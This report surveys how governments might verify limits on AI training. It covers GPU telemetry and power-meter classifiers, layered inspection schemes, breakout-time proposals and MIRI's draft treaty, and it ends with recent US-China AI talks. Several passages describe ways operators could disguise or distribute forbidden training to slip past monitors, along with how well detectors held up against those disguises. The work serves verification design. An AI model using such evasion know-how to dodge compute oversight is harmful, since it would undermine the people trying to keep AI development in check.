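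The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and made 680 more recordings. For three of the disguises, the classifier still detected at least 99% of the training, although it had not been trained on examples of that disguise. For the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88%, and an additional check for the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69%, which would lengthen a 72-day run to between 100 and 235 days.

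*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses readings that Nvidia chips already provide once a second, such as power, temperature and memory use, so it needs no external probe. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, the classifier identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari then acted as both evader and detector for five rounds, inventing new ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognize them. In the last round, the evader could study the classifier, and detection of unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43 and 87%.

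The results were better for training spread across several chips, which is the case that matters for large runs. On machines with up to eight chips, the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training. But the readings pass through software that the operator controls, so a dishonest operator could report false ones. To prevent this, the method needs chips that protect the readings from tampering, sign them, and check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

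Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work, so they may fail against a disguise that nobody anticipated. In their report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart also describe an alternative in which the verifier records only permitted work and investigates anything that looks different. Inspectors used the same principle at Fordow.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this alternative on one H200 in November 2026. He recorded the chip's current while it was idle and while it ran declared inference, then hid 188 short episodes of training within the inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the false-alarm rate for a busy chip is still very uncertain.

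The monitor's accuracy depends on the recordings of permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor flagged idle chips as suspicious 99.97% of the time, an error that inspectors would notice immediately. Recordings contaminated with training were more dangerous, because the monitor could then miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Kimpson recommends that inspectors supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and test the monitor on work they know is forbidden.

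Small error rates also add up at a large site. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier mistook other work for training about 3% of the time, which would mean about 6,000 wrongly flagged chips at a site with 200,000. If each chip produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's test, the site would produce about 23,000 false alarms an hour. A verifier would have to combine readings from many chips before acting on them. A site meter combines them automatically but loses the detail that makes the chip-level methods fast.

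### Several layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, most proposals combine several. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers for monitoring thousands of chips over several months. Each layer, once fully developed, is meant to verify compliance by itself, so that a failure in one would not defeat the whole system. The first three layers are technical, and the other three depend on people.

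| Layer | What states could use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | some security features and basic readings | reliable protection against tampering, and possibly new chips |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | early designs | trusted devices, and a way to match the data to declared work |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | meters for whole sites, and probes for single chips | trials at real sites, and tamper-proof enclosures |
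| Whistleblower programs | programs with little new technology | evidence that they work against a determined state |
| Interviews with staff | interviews, which have precedents in other agreements | a reliable way to recognize lies |
| National intelligence | existing agencies and methods | evidence that other governments can check |

States could therefore start with the three layers that depend on people. A large training run needs many skilled workers, and any of them might report it. However, Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these layers would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Baker and colleagues also expect operators to be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

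The site power meter falls between the two groups. Inspectors could clamp suitable meters onto supply cables now, but until someone tests the method at a working data center, its results would give a government little basis for accusing another state. A trial would need only one cooperative operator, so this gap could close sooner than those that require new chips.

In the six-layer plan, Baker and colleagues proposed using power sensors to estimate a site's total computing and comparing the estimate with its declared work. The later energy study, which Baker co-wrote, found that a site could still hide too much computing from a check based on total energy, unless the verifier has a good deal of other information. Using the same sensors to look for the rhythm of training is more promising, at least against synchronous runs.

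*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives a similar timeline. It concludes that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. One scheme it describes combines specialized verification hardware in data centers with a separate center, inspected by all parties, that could check sensitive computations without revealing them to rival states.

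This judgment rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency. If they do, rules that cover only the largest data centers would be inadequate, and so would using a power meter to detect one dominant run at one site.

These methods also work only where inspectors can install equipment. For undeclared sites, governments would need satellites, intelligence or electricity records. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, cites an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide have loads above 10 megawatts. A large electricity bill therefore doesn't identify an AI site, and the power company may refuse to share its records.

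### From an alarm to a response

At a declared site with working meters, detection would probably take little time compared with training. The table combines the simulated detection times with the training times for 200,000 H100s.

| Forbidden run | Time to detection | Time to finish training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unconcealed | about half an hour | 72 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, concealed | within a day in 87% of cases | 139 days |
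| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, unconcealed | about half an hour | 7 days |
| 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, concealed | within a day in 87% of cases | 2 weeks |

Detection within a day would be far faster than the IAEA's one-month goal for highly enriched uranium, and faster than the five days at Fordow. But the verifier would still have to confirm the violation. Kimpson compares an alarm from his monitor to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not prove a violation. The operator may have made a mistake or had a legitimate reason to run different work. Inspectors might need to examine records, rerun some of the declared work and interview staff. The operator might resist to protect company or military secrets.

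At Fordow, 73 days passed between the change and the IAEA's letter saying it had no further questions. If an investigation of a data center took as long, an unconcealed 72-day run would finish a day before the investigation did. Concealment would slow a run of the same size enough to leave governments about two months to act. The smaller run would finish long before the investigation ended, even if the meter detected the training in the first hour.

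Better sensors would gain at most a day in any of these cases. States could save more time by agreeing in advance how quickly an operator must answer an alarm and whether it must stop the work in the meantime. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as itself a violation, so that governments would not have to prove forbidden training before they responded. Even if the work stopped, the operator could already have copied the partly trained weights to another site and could continue the run there.

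## Proposed AI agreements that set a breakout time

Faster detection can save governments only a day or so, so negotiators who want time to respond have to lengthen the breakout time itself. The September 2026 essay on AI breakout time proposes choosing a breakout time first and then finding limits that would produce it, as American negotiators did with Iran. A draft treaty that MIRI published in November 2025 limits chips and training runs but sets no target breakout time.

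### Choosing the interval first

Governments could pause AI development with simpler rules, such as freezing every company at its current level, forbidding a particular dangerous capability, or capping the chips a company may hold and the computing it may use in one run. The essay objects that a harmless model can still leave a violator close to a dangerous one. If a permitted model is 80% of the way to being dangerous and the rest takes a few months, other governments may not find out in time.

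The author would therefore set the permitted level so that a skilled team with ample resources would need at least two to three years to get from that level to dangerous capabilities. The essay defines these as fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human help, and the ability to carry out biological attacks on people.

The margin is wider than the one year sought with Iran because the author expects the estimate to be less reliable. The work needed to enrich a kilogram of uranium is known, but nobody has a formula for the work needed to get from today's AI to a dangerous one. The author wants the actual breakout time to be at least a year so that slow institutions can react, but concedes that this figure is somewhat arbitrary. The author would accept a pause designed for three years that gave only one, whereas a pause designed for one year might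 give only four months.

Both examples assume an estimate three times the actual breakout time. With the same error, a two-year target would leave eight months, which is less than the author's minimum. The argument therefore supports a three-year target better than a two-year one.

### Deleting models and limiting chips

The author believes that in September 2026 AI was only one to two years from full self-improvement, so a freeze at the current frontier would probably leave too little time. The author therefore proposes destroying the weights of at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

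Open-weight models are only six to eight months behind, so deletion would raise the margin from 12–24 months to 18–32 months, which could still be less than two years. Developers would also remember how they built the deleted models and could probably rebuild them faster than the first time.

Limits on chips would have to provide the rest of the breakout time. The essay suggests that permitting GPT-6 with a given number of chips might give the same breakout time as permitting the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many chips. The 2015 agreement with Iran combined limits on centrifuges and uranium in a similar way. Analysts could calculate how much each of those limits contributed to the breakout time, but the factor of two for AI is only an illustration.

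The limits would also have to change. After a leak like that of the 20% efficiency gain mentioned earlier, the authority overseeing the pause might order developers to destroy the best permitted model and return to the previous one. If someone released an open-weight model above the permitted level, the authority would cut the number of chips anyone could hold.

This flexibility addresses a weakness of fixed limits, but it requires an authority that can make a company destroy a valuable product because of a leak somewhere else. The essay does not explain who would hold that power. A company could also secretly keep a copy of the weights, which would preserve its short breakout time while its honest competitors' breakout times grew longer.

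The essay makes a stronger case for controlling new chips. Specialized centrifuge materials generally have at least one Western, one Chinese and one Russian supplier, but the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used for the most advanced chips. It makes about 60 a year, at $200 million to $400 million each. Governments could therefore restrict the supply of new chips by controlling one company. They would still have to deal with the many chips already in use, a problem the essay leaves to other work.

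### MIRI's draft agreement

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), drafted at MIRI, proposes a halt, possibly lasting decades, to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Existing chips are central to the plan. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

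Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days of the agreement taking effect. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, had links between machines totaling more than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over any network. States would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

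Large data centers could stay where they are, under private ownership, and keep running existing models. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. The technical body could also restrict the links between chips so that a site could run models but not train large ones. To break out, an operator would first have to rebuild the network, which would lengthen the conversion time.

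The draft sets these limits on training:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | no approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | prohibited |

The commentary on the draft describes the middle band as requiring a report but not approval, which contradicts the article itself.

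The upper limit is about a third of the computing used to train DeepSeek-V3. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models, partly because nobody could recall the open-weight ones. A separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. They cite as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits below existing levels and made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

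### How long 16 chips would need

Scher and colleagues assume that a violator trains at reduced numerical precision, which doubles an H100's speed to 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and achieves 50% utilization. Sixteen chips would then do

16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 = 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

and would reach 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days. The other columns use the less favorable assumptions behind the earlier 72-day estimate, which were 10¹⁵ operations per second and 40% utilization.

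| Limit | 16 chips, MIRI's assumptions | 16 chips | 2,000 chips | 200,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 7.3 days | 18 days | 3.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | 73 days | 6 months | 35 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 5 years | 14 days | 3.5 hours |

The last column is a lower bound, because such small runs could not keep 200,000 chips busy.

Reaching the main limit on undeclared chips would take two years, which Scher and colleagues consider somewhat impractical. The limit on further training gives much less protection, because a group could download an open-weight model and pass 10²³ FLOP of further training in 73 days on chips it never had to declare.

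At a large declared site, an operator could pass any of the limits within hours. That would not necessarily produce a dangerous model, so the 10²⁴ limit is more like the 300 kg cap on Iran's LEU than a significant quantity. Iran exceeded that cap in July 2019, when it was still months from having enough material for a bomb. A low limit makes a violation clear early. If the dangerous level were 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the site would pass the 10²⁴ limit in a few hours but need about 72 days to reach the dangerous level.

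A violator could also spread the work over many small groups of chips. Under MIRI's assumptions, 1,000 groups of 16 chips could complete 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year if they lost no efficiency by working apart. The chips would cost about $500 million at 2025 prices. The draft forbids such networks, but a single group would look legal to inspectors who hadn't found the others.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a change meant to close this gap. It would limit an undeclared group of chips to 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, in addition to the limit on computing power. Without the memory limit, slower chips with a lot of memory could form a useful training group while staying under the limit on computing power.

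MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training at the frontier and requires five times as many groups. The violator would need tens of thousands of sites, and any technician who visited one might report the operation. The estimate comes from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to scales nobody has tried, so the conclusion is plausible but untested.

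### A short breakout time with a fast response

Scher and colleagues define breakout time as the time between a group's first attempt to create superintelligence and its success. They recognize that leaving chips in place could make this time too short. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They reject dismantling because existing AI is useful and they think monitoring is feasible.

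The plan therefore depends on a quick response. A government accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Inspectors would get into a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision to inspect it, compared with up to 24 days under the 2015 agreement with Iran. If sanctions and diplomacy failed, other states could sabotage or bomb the equipment.

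The decision to inspect could take longer than the inspection. It would require consensus on an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still monitor the other through its intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared sites, but those inspectors could not enter undeclared sites, and either country could use its veto to keep them out. The 2015 agreement with Iran avoided this problem by letting five of its eight parties decide.

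The draft also includes rules meant to keep a state from breaking out by legally withdrawing. A state could withdraw only after 12 months' notice, during which it would have to give up its large groups of chips or disable them under supervision. The council could limit yearly chip production so that no state built up a large reserve before leaving. A state determined to race might ignore its withdrawal duties, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

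The two proposals treat today's models differently partly because the models have changed. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially just by running. The essay's author thinks that GPT-6 will drastically accelerate AI research. If so, a violator could do much of its research at the inference sites that MIRI's draft permits, without breaking any limit on training. Scher and colleagues had warned that an agreement reached once models could do this would also need to control inference, which would require more intrusive inspections.

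### No significant quantity

AI has no agreed end point from which to calculate a breakout time. Analysts of Iran's program disagreed about whether a bomb took 20, 25 or 37.5 kg of weapons-grade uranium, but they could convert each amount into separative work units (SWU) and then into weeks of enrichment.

MIRI's draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, a capability no inspector could safely test. The essay's two capabilities are more specific, but models could reach them years apart. An AI that could help somebody make a biological weapon might still be unable to improve itself, so the choice of end point alone could change the breakout time considerably.

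Scher and colleagues would prefer limits based on capability but say that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. They base the limits on FLOP instead because inspectors can count them. In the 2026 conference version of their paper, they add that nobody knows what scale of training would be particularly dangerous, and that the harm from setting the limit too high justifies a cautious choice.

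This is a reasonable defense of a low limit. A government can forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP without knowing exactly where the danger begins, just as it can set a speed limit without knowing the speed at which a crash becomes fatal. But this defense does not provide a breakout time, because the distance from the limit to the danger remains unknown. The essay's permitted level depends on that distance.

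Even a cautious limit becomes less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The table applies that rate to a model that 16 H100s could train in two years.

| Years of further progress | Time on 16 H100s | Chips needed to finish in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 16 |
| 1 | 8 months | 5 to 6 |
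| 2 | 81 days | 2 |
| 3 | 27 days | 1 |

Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven. MIRI's draft would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose training much more efficient, along with the design of better AI chips and new methods of training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers and track where they worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, so monitoring them is conceivable, but a small group working on a new idea would be much harder to notice than a data center.

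### Progress that speeds itself up

The essay predicts that the last stretch before the dangerous level will go faster than earlier ones, because better models help researchers build their successors. For example, a violator starting at 80% of the dangerous level might need a year to reach it. If the rate of progress is proportional to the level already reached, starting at 60% would take 2.3 years, compared with two years at a steady pace. Lowering the permitted level therefore adds somewhat more time than a steady pace would imply, which favors the essay's approach. However, nobody knows whether progress follows this pattern, and a steeper acceleration would make any estimate based on past progress too long.

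Limits on chips could weaken self-acceleration, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. A hidden group with 16 H100s could not run many copies of a large model while also training a new one. A state that took over its own declared inference sites would not have this shortage, so self-acceleration is a greater concern in that case.

Estimates of the interval differ widely. The essay predicts full self-improvement within one to two years. Scher and colleagues cite forecasts for the automation of AI research with median dates from 2028 to 2033, up to seven years after the essay. All these estimates are for an industry working at full speed, not for a violator with fewer chips who is hiding from inspectors.

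The spread is no wider than it was for Natanz in 2011, when estimates ran from two to 19 months. But the Natanz estimates converged as analysts compared their assumptions with inspection reports and better calculations. AI forecasters have no similar measure of how much work remains. The essay's wide margin allows for this uncertainty without reducing it, and even the three-year target would fail if the estimate were off by more than a factor of three.

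### Does the nuclear model fit at all?

Some critics reject the comparison altogether. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. If no single gain in AI performance matters as much as a first nuclear weapon, a breakout time for AI has little meaning.

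Uranium enrichment is continuous too, and governments still chose 20% and 90% as useful cutoffs. The critics' point is stronger when applied to the finished product, because a bomb either produces a nuclear explosion or does not. The critics concede that superintelligence might give its creator a similarly decisive advantage, but call it an ambiguous and unproven concept. Scher and colleagues consider it likely enough to justify a halt. Whether a breakout time makes sense for AI therefore depends largely on whether AI has such a decisive threshold, and neither side can prove that it does or doesn't.

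The critics also argue that AI has no counterpart to enriched uranium, a scarce material that a few suppliers can withhold. Chips come closest, but smugglers have reportedly moved large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make comparable ones. Knowledge and trained models can be copied indefinitely.

Smuggling past American export controls is weaker evidence against an agreement that includes China, since Chinese authorities would then be helping to track the chips. The objection about knowledge is harder to answer, because MIRI's limits on chips work only if its ban on research stops better algorithms from spreading, and those are the easiest thing to copy. The ban could preserve the margin for years if it succeeded, but a single leaked method could reduce the margin everywhere at once.

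The critics prefer to build on existing regulators and standards bodies, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization. These are useful models for checking products that companies want to sell openly, but they offer little help against a government that secretly trains a forbidden model, which is the problem both breakout proposals address.

### What governments have agreed

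Neither proposal is in force. MIRI's draft requires the participation of the United States and China, which have discussed much narrower measures. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and they also agreed to create a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November.

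On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not indicate whether the incident channel was working yet.

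Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterward that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

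BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader commitment, but BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, and the statements from Bessent and Xinhua do not confirm its account. None of the specific commitments reported from these talks limits the size of a training run or requires a state to declare its data centers.

Trump also rejected global regulation of AI, or anything else that might restrain it, in his speech at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, according to Interfax-Ukraine, although he said its bad elements needed careful handling. The American and Chinese governments still disagreed about American restrictions on advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. That dispute matters for any breakout agreement because each country would have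 to let the other count its chips.

The incident channel matches one of the preparatory steps that Scher and colleagues recommend, a hotline between the American and Chinese governments. They expect an agreement to grow in stages from such measures. A hotline could help confirm a violation sooner, but it would not lengthen the breakout time.
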